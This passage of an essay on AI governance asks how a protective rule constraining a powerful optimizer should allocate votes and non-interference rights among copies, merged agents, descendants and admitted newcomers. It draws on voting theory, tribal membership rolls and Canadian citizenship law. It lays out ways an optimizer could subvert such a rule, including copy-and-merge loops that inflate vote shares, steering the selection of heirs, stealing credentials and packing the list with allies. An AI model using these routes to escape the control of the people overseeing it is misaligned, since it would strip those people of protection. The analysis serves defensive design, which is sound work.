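Economists and computer scientists have studied a related problem, in which one participant poses as several. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, credit Makoto Yokoo and colleagues with introducing false-name-proofness in 2004. A procedure is false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by taking part under additional names.

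Yokoo and colleagues studied Internet auctions. Suppose two items are for sale in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, where each winner pays the loss that its presence causes to the other bidders. B values the pair at 8 and a single item at nothing. A values the pair at 7, so it loses if it bids honestly. Instead, A bids 7 for the first item under one name and 7 for the second under another. These bids total 14, which exceeds B's 8, so A's two names win both items. The first name pays 1, because the other bidders would have had a total value of 8 without it and have 7 with it. The second name pays 1 for the same reason. A therefore pays 2 for a pair it values at 7, although B values the pair more. Yokoo and colleagues proved that this auction is not false-name-proof, and that no false-name-proof auction for combinations of items can guarantee an efficient allocation.

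The results for voting are more restrictive. Vincent Conitzer (2008) looked for randomized voting rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, give nobody a reason to vote more than once, and never make anyone worse off for voting. According to Bonifacio and Fioravanti, he found that such a rule picks an option at random with some fixed probability, and otherwise picks two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, that option wins. If even one voter disagrees, a fair coin decides, so a vote of 13 to 1 has the same effect as a vote of 7 to 7.

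Bonifacio and Fioravanti consider a milder form of false-name-proofness, under which a voter must not gain by repeating the same vote. They also require participation, meaning that nobody does worse by voting than by staying away. They first show that, with strict preferences, repeating a vote never changes the result. False-name-proofness implies that the result can't be better for a voter who adds a second, identical vote, and participation implies that it can't be worse, so it must be the same.

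A case with two options shows why this is so restrictive. One voter prefers X to Y and another prefers Y to X. Swapping the names of the options gives the same two preferences, but each is now held by the other voter. A rule that treats voters alike must give the same answer as before, while a rule that treats options alike must switch its answer, so no rule without chance can do both. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that false-name-proofness and participation force a rule to treat voters alike, and that no such rule can treat the options alike when voters may have any preferences.

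The result is more encouraging for some choices about sets of objects. Fioravanti and Massó (2024) found that if each voter's opinion of an object doesn't depend on which other objects are chosen, the workable rules accept an object either if at least one person votes for it or only if everyone does. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that this result no longer holds once voters may care about combinations. Their example is a member of a hiring committee who would welcome either of two professors but expects chaos if the department hires both.

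The unanimous version works much like non-interference rights. The optimizer may intrude only with the consent of everyone it would intrude upon, so a tenth identical refusal from A's line adds nothing to the first. This is why copying does so little damage to these rights. But a majority vote depends on how many copies vote, which a false-name-proof rule must ignore.

The impossibility results apply only when nobody can tell whether two names belong to the same voter. A hybrid rule keeps a record of each line, so it can divide a claim among copies instead of treating every name alike. If A becomes ten instances with 2% each and they all vote as A would have, a simple majority vote comes out as it would have without the copying.

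The theory also concerns one voter with many names, whereas copies are separate agents that may come to disagree. A designer needs a slightly different property, that no line gains total weight by copying. Dividing claims by branch ensures this if the records are complete.

Where records are unreliable, a designer can make extra identities expensive. Bonifacio and Fioravanti mention Wagman and Conitzer's work on costly voting and its relevance to blockchain systems that charge people to take part. RogerDearnaley's requirement of a biological birth also makes extra identities expensive. Such a cost deters copying only while it exceeds the value of another vote. It would probably deter most people from buying a thousand votes on a minor matter, but not a wealthy optimizer from buying control of a protected list.

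### Counting the instances of AI systems

Complete records would be hard to obtain for present AI systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes sub-agents, which an AI agent creates for part of a task and often destroys afterwards, from copies that persist and do their own work. It calls both "replicants", and calls an agent together with everything acting under its authority a "collection". Unlike a corporation, which has to register a subsidiary, an AI agent can create replicants without registering them or recording the authority under which each one acts, and the person legally responsible may not know that they exist.

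*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives an example of how quickly the number of agents becomes unclear. A user asks an AI agent to improve a slow home connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the systems used a defence contractor's network. The eighteen instances could count as one agent, because they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

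Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identification, which ties each action to a responsible human, from thick identification, which divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that penalties can influence the unit that acted. They illustrate thick identification with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty does will not deter Betty. But if both are satisfied as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes or transfer her own assets to Betty before a court can seize them. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

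This test makes sense for liability, where it supports making copies with common goals jointly responsible for debts, but it would be dangerous for non-interference rights. Arbel and colleagues point out that if all instances of a model share the same goals, ending one conversation need not count as a shutdown, because the others still pursue those goals. If a protective rule counted agents this way, the optimizer could kill nine of A's ten instances and report that A was still alive.

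Using the test to divide shares is also risky, because copies that want extra votes or want to avoid joint debts have a reason to pretend that their goals have diverged. Counting by history reflects what the agents are like now less accurately, but it gives them less to gain from pretending.

One could try to avoid counting individuals. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that systems which people can clone, fork or move between machines are hard to separate into individuals, and that tying each individual to its hardware fails when the same hardware runs different models. It considers estimating the total number of basic computations instead. This may help in judging how much digital thought is going on, but basing votes on it would give the most influence to whoever could afford the most computers.

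Arbel and colleagues' own solution, a legal entity called an A-corp that humans own and AIs run, suggests a better way to hold a line's share. An A-corp holds property in its own name and acts only when an AI presents the A-corp's secure digital certificate. The managing AI can give other AIs limited permissions, and it has a strong incentive to choose only AIs that share its goals, because it could lose the A-corp's resources if it chose wrongly. A protective rule could similarly keep one account for each founder's line. New copies would get access to part of that account without adding to its total. The weakness is that an optimizer that steals the certificate could vote for the whole line.

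### When agents merge

Merging raises the reverse problem. Suppose B and C become a single agent, BC. If the rule adds their shares, BC has 40%. If BC keeps only one share, four shares remain, so BC, A, D and E have 25% each.

Keeping one share follows the principle of one agent, one vote. But it takes 15 percentage points from B and C, who might otherwise have good reasons to merge, and gives 5 points each to A, D and E, who would therefore profit from pressing B and C to merge. Adding the shares together leaves the other founders' shares unchanged, but it concentrates power, since three founders who merge hold 60%. Three founders who always voted together would have the same majority, but any of them could leave that alliance, which may be impossible after a merger. If this is a concern, the designer could cap the votes of any single agent and hold the excess in reserve, so that the other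 founders don't gain from the cap.

The merged agent needs only one full non-interference right, because there is only one agent left to protect. Merger could therefore be used to get rid of founders. Tim Chan, who studies how utilitarians should count copies, describes a similar problem for welfare. If everybody merges into one mind that then suffers terribly, standard utilitarianism counts one sufferer, although many people had that future ahead of them. Chan also cites the philosopher Tim Campbell's case of 1,000 people who merge into one being who suffers. Chan proposes weighting each possible future by how likely someone is to continue into it. Splitting then divides the future among the copies, and merging adds the portions back together, just as shares are divided and added.

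An optimizer that merged all five founders would have one agent to respect instead of five. The rule should therefore treat an unwanted merger as a violation of each merged agent's right, whatever the condition of the resulting agent.

#### Consent and reversal

In a comment on Dai's story, red75 asked whether it is ethical to forcibly merge with one's own copy. When jimrandomh recommended settling such matters before copying, red75 replied that the second copy might have a sudden insight that changed its goals, and might be unable to persuade the first to release it from the agreement.

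A strong objection to letting an earlier promise bind a copy to merge is that the copy is by then an agent with its own right not to be altered. If A could waive that right in advance, the optimizer would need to persuade A only once to obtain any number of unprotected copies. The promise can still govern shares. Suppose A agrees that its copy will hold half of A's share for a year and then merge back. If the copy then refuses to merge, it stays alive and unaltered, but its half returns to A. The copy may feel pressure to merge in order to keep a vote, which is a real harm, but a much smaller one than forced merger.

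Consent to merger is also unusual because the agents that gave it are no longer there to withdraw it. The merged agent may be glad it happened, but that is weak evidence that B and C were right to agree, since the merger itself may have made it glad. A designer could require a waiting period, a trial in which B and C share some memories while remaining separate, and a stored record of each from just before the merger.

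Those records can be used to restore B and C, but restoring them doesn't undo the merger. BC is now an agent with its own non-interference right, so nobody may dismantle it without its consent. If B and C are restored while BC continues, there are three agents, and if B and C receive one share each while BC keeps two, the total for the two lines doubles from two to four. The rule should let restoration move shares between agents but not create new ones. BC could agree at the merger that a restored B would take back B's share, or BC could give up that share later.

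#### Outsiders who absorb a founder

An outsider, X, might merge with B to get B's place on the list. Suppose the merged agent takes 95% of its character from X and 5% from B. If the rule adds their shares, X's zero and B's one fifth add up to one fifth, so X gets a founder's vote without any of the other founders agreeing. This is similar to annexation in research on weighted voting, where one player takes over another's voting weight.

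Nozick's closest-predecessor condition handles this example correctly, because the merged agent's closest predecessor is X, so it can't be identical with B. But his criterion would pass B's whole share to an agent that was 51% B and 49% X, if it was close enough to B. A designer could require the merged agent to meet the minimum closeness to B and also let the other founders decide whether an agent with a large outside component may vote. Until they decide, B's fifth stays in reserve, but the merged agent can have a full non-interference right, which prevents the optimizer from treating B as abandoned.

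B's consent is necessary here but shouldn't be enough to secure the share. Otherwise a founder could sell its vote by merging with the buyer. The optimizer would be the most dangerous buyer, because merging with a willing founder would make it one of the agents it must not harm and give it a vote on what it may do, and perhaps a right not to be altered. The rule should forbid the optimizer from merging with any agent on the list, even if that agent consents.

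### The copy-and-merge loop

Rules for copying and merging that each seem reasonable may work badly together. Suppose agent A starts with one share, copies itself once and then merges with the copy.

| Rule for copying | Rule for merger | Shares after copying | Shares after merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy gets as much as A | Add the shares | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| The copy gets as much as A | Keep one share | 1 + 1 | 1 |
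| A and the copy divide A's share | Add the shares | ½ + ½ | 1 |
| A and the copy divide A's share | Keep one portion | ½ + ½ | ½ |

The first combination lets A double its holding and end up as a single agent again. A can repeat the process, and after n rounds it has 2ⁿ shares, while B, C, D and E still have one each.

| Rounds | A's shares | A's portion of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
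| 1 | 2 | 33.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 66.7% |
| 5 | 32 | 88.9% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.6% |

Ten rounds give A almost complete control, and A never needs to run more than two instances at once. Dr. Evil needed room for a trillion copies, which anyone who looked would have found. After A's ten rounds there are still five agents, as at the start, so counting them would not reveal what A had done. Limiting how many copies may exist at once would not prevent it either.

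The loop is slower if every copy receives one standard share, no matter how many A holds. A then gains one share per round and has 11 after ten rounds, which is still a majority at 73% of the total.

In the second combination, A has two shares after copying itself and returns to one when it merges. It can therefore copy itself just before an important vote and merge just after it. To prevent this, the designer would have to restrict when A can copy itself, and founders would have to predict which votes will matter. The fourth combination has no such loophole, but merging leaves A with half the share it had before it divided. An optimizer could ruin A by repeatedly persuading it to divide and recombine, since ten rounds would leave it with 1/1,024 of a share.

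Only the third combination leaves A's total at one share throughout. The general condition is that neither copying nor merger may change the sum of the shares held by the agents involved:

shares before the event = shares after the event

The system can check this automatically each time it updates the list, without deciding whether anyone's identity has survived. It should reject any update that fails, but give every new agent its non-interference right whether or not the update passes.

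The check depends on classifying the event correctly. If children receive new shares, A could alter a copy until it was just too different to be a continuer, register it as a child, and later merge with it. Each round would add another share.

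## Extending protection to descendants

An agent gains by registering an altered copy as a child only if children get something that copies do not. A designer could remove that temptation by giving children nothing. But they would then have no protection at all, because a child is not a continuer of either parent. Take the earlier weights of 0.5 for memory, 0.4 for values and 0.1 for hardware. A child of D who shares 0.7 of D's values, but has none of D's memories and a separate body, scores:

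0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.28

The minimum in the earlier examples was 0.6. Lowering it to 0.28 would cover the child, along with any student who had picked up that much of D's outlook.

If the founders are human and the rule protects only them, then about 120 years after the list's date they will all be dead and the rule will protect nobody. The optimizer could wait until then, and in the meantime it could control founders by threatening their children. The rule should therefore give a full non-interference right to every descendant of a founder, however many generations later and whoever the other parent is.

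The designer also has to decide when this right begins. For a human child, it could begin at conception, at birth or at some point in between. The rule binds only the optimizer, so an early date would leave parents free to make their own choices, but it would prevent an optimizer that ran the hospitals from assisting with an abortion. For a software child, the right should begin when the parents finish designing it. If it began only when the program first ran, the optimizer could edit the program just before then.

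### Shares for children and grandchildren

Suppose D and E have three children, each of whom has two children with a partner from outside the lines. A, B and C have none, and everyone is still alive. The designer could give every descendant a new full share, make parents split what they hold equally with their children, or create new shares only up to some limit, in this example the first generation.

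| Rule | D and E's family in total | A, B and C each | Each grandchild |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new full share for every descendant | 78.6% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Shares taken from the parents | 40% | 20% | 2.7% |
| New shares for the first generation only | 62.5% | 12.5% | 0% |

The first rule is close to what democracies do when children reach voting age. It works there because births are slow, electorates are large and children often disagree with their parents. In a group of five, it lets one ordinary family outvote everyone else within a generation.

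Taking a child's share of the vote from its parents leaves the shares of A, B and C unchanged. A also gains nothing by calling a copy a child, since its line holds one-fifth of the vote either way. But large inequalities can build up between lines. If A's line has one child in each generation and B's has three, then after four generations A's line may consist of one person with 20% of the vote, and B's of 81 people with about 0.25% each. Passing shares on only at death would spare parents an immediate loss, but the child of an artificial founder that never dies would then never vote.

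The third rule gives the six grandchildren no vote, so D and E's family will have no votes once the older generations die.

### Fast reproduction

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. They expect societies would then restrict reproduction, because otherwise a few people would bankrupt any welfare system.

Software could reproduce at something like this speed. Suppose A and every agent in its line each make one child a day, so that the line doubles daily. After thirty days its size is:

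2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

Three days later, A's line outnumbers 8 billion humans. A human population growing 1% a year takes about 70 years to double and about 2,100 years to double thirty times. If every child gets a full share, A's line has half of all votes after two days and two-thirds after three.

Hardware limits would probably stop daily doubling well before the thirtieth day, but Shulman and Bostrom think growth could continue for as long as new minds earn enough to pay for the machines they run on. This could push wages down to the cost of those machines. They also expect economic pressure to delete obsolete minds and replace them with newer editions. If those minds were descendants of founders, an optimizer that ran the data centres would need their consent to delete them, and would otherwise have to keep them running or paused.

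In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman say that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. Like all their propositions, this one is tentative. It depends on reliability as well as numbers, because if a billion children voted by coin toss, their votes would almost cancel out.

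A protective rule seems safer if it changes how votes are allocated than if it regulates the creation of agents. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including by monitoring private computers. The optimizer might well be the most capable monitor, and giving it that job would permit it to search for and prevent new agents that it would otherwise have to leave alone. A rule that takes children's voting shares out of their parents' shares needs no such monitoring, because a child that A makes in secret adds nothing to A's votes.

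Shulman and Bostrom also mention allocating reproduction permits by quota. A quota could limit new shares instead of births. If each agent can create one new share every 25 years and the other founders create none, A's line needs 75 years instead of three days to reach two-thirds of the vote. If every line gets the same number of new shares, each of the five lines always holds a fifth of the vote, as it would if children's shares came from their parents.

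### Equal status regardless of origin

Limiting the votes of mass-produced children could look like treating them as lesser beings. Bostrom and Shulman propose a principle of "ontogeny non-discrimination" (ontogeny is how something comes to exist). Under this principle, two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one was born and the other was made in a factory.

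Bostrom and Shulman add that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, and that practical reasons can sometimes justify legal discrimination. In their example, the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-replicated copies, but not of similar minds with a different origin, to reduce the incentive to make such copies and the damage they could do.

Withholding votes from unauthorised copies of a founder involves the same trade-off, which does not justify leaving the copies unprotected. Killing them would punish the wrong party, and if they had no protection, an optimizer that could influence the law would have a reason to make more kinds of reproduction illegal.

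A hybrid rule is hard to reconcile fully with the principle. Suppose D makes a child and an outsider makes an exactly similar agent. The rule protects D's child at once, but protects the outsider's agent only if the covered agents admit it. A designer who accepts equal status can defend this as a practical measure against outsiders manufacturing members. That is a good reason to withhold votes from the outsider's agent, but a rather weak reason to let the optimizer kill it.

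### Raising a human child as a benchmark

RogerDearnaley, whose scheme for uploads ties each vote to a biological birth, also suggests that no other way of creating a voter should be significantly faster, cheaper or more predictable than having a human child and raising it to eighteen to share one's opinions. He doesn't think other methods need to be illegal, as long as they can't outcompete ordinary parenthood.

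Speed has to be measured in calendar time. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones, and at a thousand times human speed, eighteen years of experience take less than a week. But if the designer sets the voting age at eighteen calendar years, a child running at that speed must live through 18,000 years of experience before it can vote, which seems very unjust.

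A delay also does little against mass production, since the optimizer could start a million children on the same day. Cost and predictability matter more there. Suppose a child costs c to raise and votes with its parent with probability p whenever there are two options. Each child adds p expected votes for the parent's side and 1 − p against it, so the price of one net vote is:

c / (2p − 1)

If a human child costs $300,000 and agrees with its parent 60% of the time, the parent gains 0.2 net votes on average, at $1.5 million per net vote. A designed child that always agrees would have to cost at least $1.5 million for its vote to be no cheaper. RogerDearnaley's test is stricter because it rules out a more predictable child at any price, which is sensible when the buyer may be an optimizer with enormous resources.

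The protection still depends on the size of the electorate. If each perfectly obedient child costs $300,000, the optimizer would have to spend about $2.4 quadrillion to outvote 8 billion people. A needs only four such children, at a total cost of $1.2 million, to outvote B, C, D and E. Even an ordinary large family could outvote them if its members agreed, so the test cannot protect a short list.

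The optimizer could also change the benchmark. If it ran the schools and raised agreement from 60% to 90%, the price of a net vote through human children would fall from $1.5 million to $375,000. Fixing the benchmark when the system starts would stop other methods from becoming acceptable as human upbringing became more predictable, but the optimizer could still gain votes through the schools. For a small founding group, the better safeguard is to take children's shares out of their parents' shares.

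### When the optimizer selects or designs the offspring

An agent counts as a descendant only if a covered agent "produced" it, but that word can be read very loosely. The optimizer might design a mind, add one line of code from a covered agent D, and register the result as D's child. The designer can accept this loose reading for non-interference rights, because the optimizer gains nothing from having another agent it must leave alone. But a descendant should receive a share only if D consents, and that share should come out of D's own.

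That stops the optimizer from adding votes, but it can still influence who inherits the existing ones. If it designs an heir for each of the five founders, agents of its own design will hold every vote once the founders die. Each line still has the same number of votes, and the optimizer has not violated anyone's non-interference right, because the heirs did not exist when it chose their characters. Hubinger's concern about injustice to future people is especially serious here.

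Selection is harder to notice than design. Suppose D and E can choose among 1,000 embryos, or 1,000 candidate programs, and the optimizer advises them. Picking one of 1,000 gives about 10 bits of influence by Yudkowsky's measure. If the candidates' future sympathy for the optimizer follows a bell curve and the optimizer can predict it, the optimizer can recommend the most sympathetic candidate, which will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. D and E would be the child's parents on any ordinary definition, and they might never suspect that the optimizer had steered their choice.

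Shulman and Bostrom consider a friendlier version of this, in which people engineer new minds to uphold the rights and privileges of existing humans. They recognise that shaping a child's inclinations before birth may be wrong in itself, which is how many people see the genetic engineering of sperm or eggs. But they suggest that a digital mind may have no natural default to leave alone, since its programmers have to give it some preferences, and that it may be possible to spare it the inner conflict an engineered human could suffer.

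These points are reasonable when the people choosing the preferences are trustworthy, but a protective rule can't assume that the optimizer is. Bostrom and Shulman themselves warn that informed consent is an unreliable safeguard when somebody has engineered it, or when one unusually compliant individual can copy itself into a large exploited underclass.

The rule should therefore forbid the optimizer to choose or recommend the characteristics of a founder's offspring. Where there is no natural default, a lottery can supply one. For example, a public coin toss could decide which parent each of a software child's settings comes from. Parents will still want to avoid serious diseases, so the designer could let the optimizer screen for conditions on a fixed list. Without such a list, the optimizer could classify disobedience as a disorder and screen for it. A drawback of the ban is that some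 children will have problems that a better-informed adviser would have prevented.

The optimizer should also not create descendants that are likely to be miserable. Bostrom and Shulman would try to avoid creating such minds even if those minds would approve of being created, particularly because someone could have engineered that approval.

### Base rolls and ancestry minimums

Some Native American nations have long used membership rules much like a hybrid rule. They start from a base roll, which lists members at a particular time, and extend membership to those members' descendants.

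The Cherokee Nation grants citizenship to people who can trace their ancestry to at least one person on the Dawes Rolls, a federal census of its citizens taken between 1898 and 1906. The rolls recorded a "blood quantum", or fraction of Cherokee ancestry, for each person listed as Cherokee by blood. These fractions ranged from 4/4 to 1/256, according to the Cherokee Nation's *Miscellaneous Frequently Asked Questions*. Citizenship requires no minimum fraction, so descendants of someone recorded at 1/256 qualify on the same terms as descendants of someone recorded at 4/4.

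The constitution of the Minnesota Chippewa Tribe (2021) uses a roll of 14 April 1941. Children born between then and 3 July 1961 needed a parent on that roll and an application by July 1962. Children born later must have a parent who is a member and at least one-quarter Minnesota Chippewa ancestry, and somebody must apply within a year of the birth. If a founder has full ancestry and each generation marries outside the tribe, the fraction after n generations is:

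(1/2)ⁿ

| Generation | Fraction | Meets the one-quarter minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 1/2 | Yes |
| Grandchild | 1/4 | Yes |
| Great-grandchild | 1/8 | No |

Marrying into another Native nation has the same effect, because only Minnesota Chippewa ancestry counts.

The tribe did not originally want this minimum. Its executive committee passed resolutions to keep descent as the only criterion, but the US Secretary of the Interior would not approve them, according to Native News Online's *Minnesota Chippewa Tribe Votes to Remove Blood Quantum from Enrollment Requirements*. MPR News' *Minnesota Chippewa Tribe awaits results of blood quantum referendum vote* (2022) reports that the tribe had about 40,000 members by 2022, fewer than 20% of them children. It attributes the phrase "mathematical termination" to Doerfler, who had advised the White Earth Nation, one of the tribe's six member bands,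 on constitutional reform. In MPR News' *White Earth Nation vote could end 'blood quantum' tribal membership requirement* (2013), she predicted that by about 2080 nobody alive would have the required quarter.

Members of the Minnesota Chippewa Tribe voted in 2022 to remove the minimum blood requirement for membership. The vote was advisory, and less than a quarter of the roughly 32,500 eligible voters took part, according to the Star Tribune's *Minnesota Chippewa Tribe citizens vote to remove blood requirement for membership*.

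The Crow Tribe in Montana, which also requires one-quarter ancestry, considered resetting the fractions. La Nación's *Crow Legislature rejects bill to expand enrollment* describes a bill to treat every living member, more than 14,000 people, as having 100% Crow ancestry. This would in effect have created a new base roll, but it would only have postponed the problem, since those members' great-grandchildren could fail the test again after three generations of outside marriage. The tribe's attorney said that federal agents had originally assigned different fractions to children of the same parents, and such mistakes affect all of a person's descendants.

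A fractional minimum would seriously weaken a non-interference right, because the optimizer could introduce D's descendants to attractive outsiders for three generations, after which D's great-grandchildren would have no protection. It is easier to see why people might want a minimum for shares, since Crow enrolment affects who can vote and get health services and scholarships. But the minimum need not apply to every share. The Minnesota Chippewa constitution lets non-member descendants benefit from certain awards against the US government, if the awards are for descendants.

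Accepting any descendant, with no minimum share of ancestry, is safer, but it preserves any omissions from the base roll. The commission that compiled the Dawes Rolls required applicants to live in Indian Territory, so a Cherokee family living elsewhere could be left out, and descendants of such a family cannot now qualify through it. The Cherokee Nation also does not accept DNA results, family photographs or material from genealogy websites as proof. Such strict requirements make forgery harder, but they exclude some real descendants whose documents are missing.

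### Canadian citizenship by descent

Canada used to limit citizenship by descent to the first generation born abroad. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-3* (2025) explains that a citizen parent could pass citizenship to a child born abroad only if the parent was born in Canada or naturalised there before the child's birth. In December 2023, an Ontario court found parts of this limit unconstitutional. The government did not appeal, and a new law took effect on 15 December 2025.

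Under the new law, people born abroad before that date to a Canadian parent are generally citizens even if the parent was also born abroad. For later births, if the family's citizenship already comes by descent, Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Citizenship Act (2025)* (2025) requires a citizen parent to have spent at least 1,095 days (three years) in Canada before the birth. The Government of Canada's *CIMM* (2025) compares this with the time immigrants must spend in the country before naturalisation. The official text of Justice Canada's *Citizenship Act* (1985), current to 28 April 2026, shows no amendment after 15 December 2025.

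Each generation can meet the new condition afresh, whereas a fraction of ancestry falls with each outside marriage. A family could live abroad indefinitely and remain Canadian if each parent spent three years in Canada before having children. A similar condition might be fair for shares, because it would give votes to descendants whose families still took part in the group. It would be dangerous for non-interference rights, because the optimizer could end a line's protection by making it hard for parents to travel.

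The statute also lets a person be a citizen if their parent, or both that parent and a grandparent, would have become citizens under the new law but died before it took effect. A protective rule needs a more general version of this provision, so that no ancestor's death ends protection for later generations.

The Canadian change also shows how hard it can be to predict how many people a descent rule covers. Immigration officials expected fewer than 5,000 new citizens a year, according to Western Standard's *Nearly 380,000 immigrants became Canadian citizens last year*, while the Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated about 115,000 over five years. *More than 6,000 granted Canadian citizenship proof under new rules* (Otis, 2026) reports that more than 6,100 people had obtained proof of citizenship under the new rules by 31 May 2026. Many applicants were searching archives for records of ancestors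 who had left Canada generations earlier. In August, *Canada sees surge in citizenship applications amid anxiety over Trump policies* (Ellsworth, 2026) put the backlog of certificate applications of all kinds at about 120,000 and the wait at 25 months. By September the wait was almost three years, according to *Proof-of-citizenship applications surge, estimated wait time is almost 3 years* (Raaj, 2026).

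People who become citizens automatically by law are already citizens while they wait for the certificate that proves it. A non-interference right should work the same way. The optimizer should have to leave alone anyone who may be a descendant until the records show otherwise, because it could irreversibly harm someone during a three-year wait. Shares, however, can be withheld until descent is proved.

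Protection by descent does not cover a child's other parent if that parent comes from outside every line. Unless the covered agents have some way to admit him, the optimizer could kill the husband of D's daughter without violating any right of his under the rule, even though their children are protected.

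## Admitting newcomers by consent

D's son-in-law belongs to no founder's line, so under a hybrid rule he can join the list only if agents already on it agree to admit him. The designer has to specify who votes on a candidate, how many votes are needed, what newcomers receive, and whether they can vote on later candidates. Economists and computer scientists have studied similar choices in clubs and learned societies, whose members elect new members. Their models include members who act strategically but no optimizer that can create candidates, so some of the results need adjusting.

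### Who votes

Every covered agent has a non-interference right, including copies of B that B never authorised. If every covered agent could also vote on admissions, the optimizer could make a hundred such copies and use their votes to admit whomever it liked. Votes should therefore be proportional to shares, so that A's line casts a fifth of the votes whether it contains one agent or a million. Neither the optimizer nor the candidate should vote.

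This gives the founders' lines an advantage over later arrivals, but some asymmetry may be unavoidable. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recounts Cheng and Friedman's proof that no reputation system that treats all participants symmetrically can resist fake identities, although some asymmetric systems can. A list of founders supplies the asymmetry because the founders' standing doesn't depend on anyone's vote.

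### When a single vote is enough

The lowest possible threshold is one vote. *Voting for Voters*, by Barberà, Maschler and Shalev (written in 1998, published in 2001), models a society with this rule. The founders and candidates are fixed from the start. The society lasts a known number of periods and holds an election at the beginning of each, in which members may vote for as many candidates as they like. Anyone who gets a vote joins and can vote from the next election on. Members can't resign or expel one another, and they all know each other's preferences. In the simplest version, a member gains 1 for each period spent with a friend and loses slightly more than 1 for each period spent with an enemy.

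Members can vote for their friends if there is only one election, but when there are several, a friend who is admitted may then bring in enemies. Barberà and colleagues give an example with one founder and four periods, here called years. The founder has five friends. Each friend likes only one person, a protégé. The protégés all like only Xavier, Xavier likes only Yves, and Yves likes nobody. Each person regards everyone they don't like as an enemy.

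Suppose the founder admits all five friends in year one. The friends admit their protégés in year two. The protégés wait until year four to admit Xavier, because if he joined earlier, he would have time to admit Yves, whom they dislike. The founder gets five friends for four years, but also five protégés for three years and Xavier for one.

The founder does better by waiting until year two to admit the friends. If the friends then admitted their protégés in year three, the protégés would admit Xavier in year four. Each friend would gain a year with a protégé but lose slightly more from a year with Xavier, so the friends wait until year four to admit their protégés.

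The founder can do better still by admitting Yves, an enemy, along with the friends in year one. With Yves already there, the protégés would have no reason to delay admitting Xavier. The friends foresee this and keep their protégés out until the last year. If we ignore the small extra loss from enemies, the totals are as follows.

| Founder's choice | Years with friends | Years with enemies | Total |
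|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the friends in year one | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Admit the friends in year two | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Admit the friends and Yves in year one | 20 | 9 | 11 |

So a vote may not show whether the voter wants the candidate. D might be fond of a son-in-law but oppose him because of the people he would bring in, and A might support a stranger only to frighten somebody else.

When one vote is enough to admit a candidate, no founder can keep out someone another member votes for. Barberà and colleagues point out that if every member votes for every candidate, no single member can change the result by voting differently, so the society may admit people whom all the founders dislike. In another of their examples, two founders each have a friend who would later bring in enemies. If both founders wait to admit their friends, each scores 0. If only one admits a friend, that founder scores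 1 and the other −3. If both do, each scores −4. This is the game of chicken, and either founder might try to win it by being the first to commit to admitting their friend.

Founders can also threaten one another with admissions. If there are enough candidates whom everybody dislikes, members can enforce almost any agreement before the last period by threatening to admit them all if anyone breaks it. Barberà and colleagues doubt that people would usually carry out this threat, because it would wreck the society. But an optimizer could supply such candidates, and it might not care about the damage to the society.

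### Packing the list

Requiring a simple majority to admit newcomers seems safer than requiring a single vote, but it can still let a majority get around a higher threshold for amending the rule. Suppose five agents have votes, and amendments need three-quarters of the votes. A, B and C want an amendment, and D and E oppose it. A, B and C have only 60% of the votes, so they can't pass it. But they can vote 3 to 2 to admit three allies, each with a full new vote. The amendment then has six of eight votes, which is exactly 75%.

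Raising the amendment threshold makes this slower without preventing it. If the threshold is t, the number of allies that A, B and C need is:

n ≥ (5t − 3) / (1 − t)

They need 3 allies at a 75% threshold, 15 at 90% and 195 at 99%. For an optimizer that can make candidates on demand, making 195 allies is not much harder than making 3.

The United States Constitution has the same gap. Congress can admit a state by simple majority, but an amendment needs ratification by three-quarters of the states, according to commentary from the US government's publishing office, GPO (2022). Dakota Free Press' *Harvard Law Note Proposes 127 New States to Fix Unequal Representation* (2020) quotes an anonymous *Harvard Law Review* proposal to exploit this difference. Congress would shrink Washington, D.C., to a few federal buildings, admit its 127 neighbourhoods as states, and use their votes to pass four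 amendments that would make representation more equal. Ratification would then need 133 of 177 states. If all the new states ratified, only six of the existing fifty would have to join them, compared with 38 today. A blogger had described the general trick in 2007 as an impractical way to make the country a dictatorship, according to The Universe of Discourse's *A serious proposal to exploit the loophole in the U.S. Constitution* (2020).

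The Constitution forbids depriving a state of its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. One of the four amendments would transfer the Senate's power to another body, which would apparently leave every state with an equal vote in a chamber that had lost its power. A rule that forbids removing D's non-interference right should therefore also forbid amendments that narrow what counts as interference.

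Tom McClintock, a Republican congressman, has proposed requiring a two-thirds vote to admit states, according to GovTrack Insider's *Constitutional amendment would require new states be admitted with two-thirds votes*. A two-thirds rule makes it harder to pack the membership with allies, but still allows it if amendments need three-quarters. Seven members out of ten, too few to amend, could admit two allies and then have 9 of 12 votes, which is enough. The admission threshold has to be at least as high as the amendment threshold, so that any group able to pack the membership could already have passed its amendment.

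It also matters how large a majority is needed to change these thresholds. *In the Beginning there were n Agents* (Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon, 2020) considers how the founders of an egalitarian community could choose a rule for making and amending its decisions. Talmon and Shapiro (2021) warn that if a simple majority can change the rule, three-fifths of the voters can lower a two-thirds requirement to three-fifths and then get their way. They add that a rule too difficult to change may lead to revolt.

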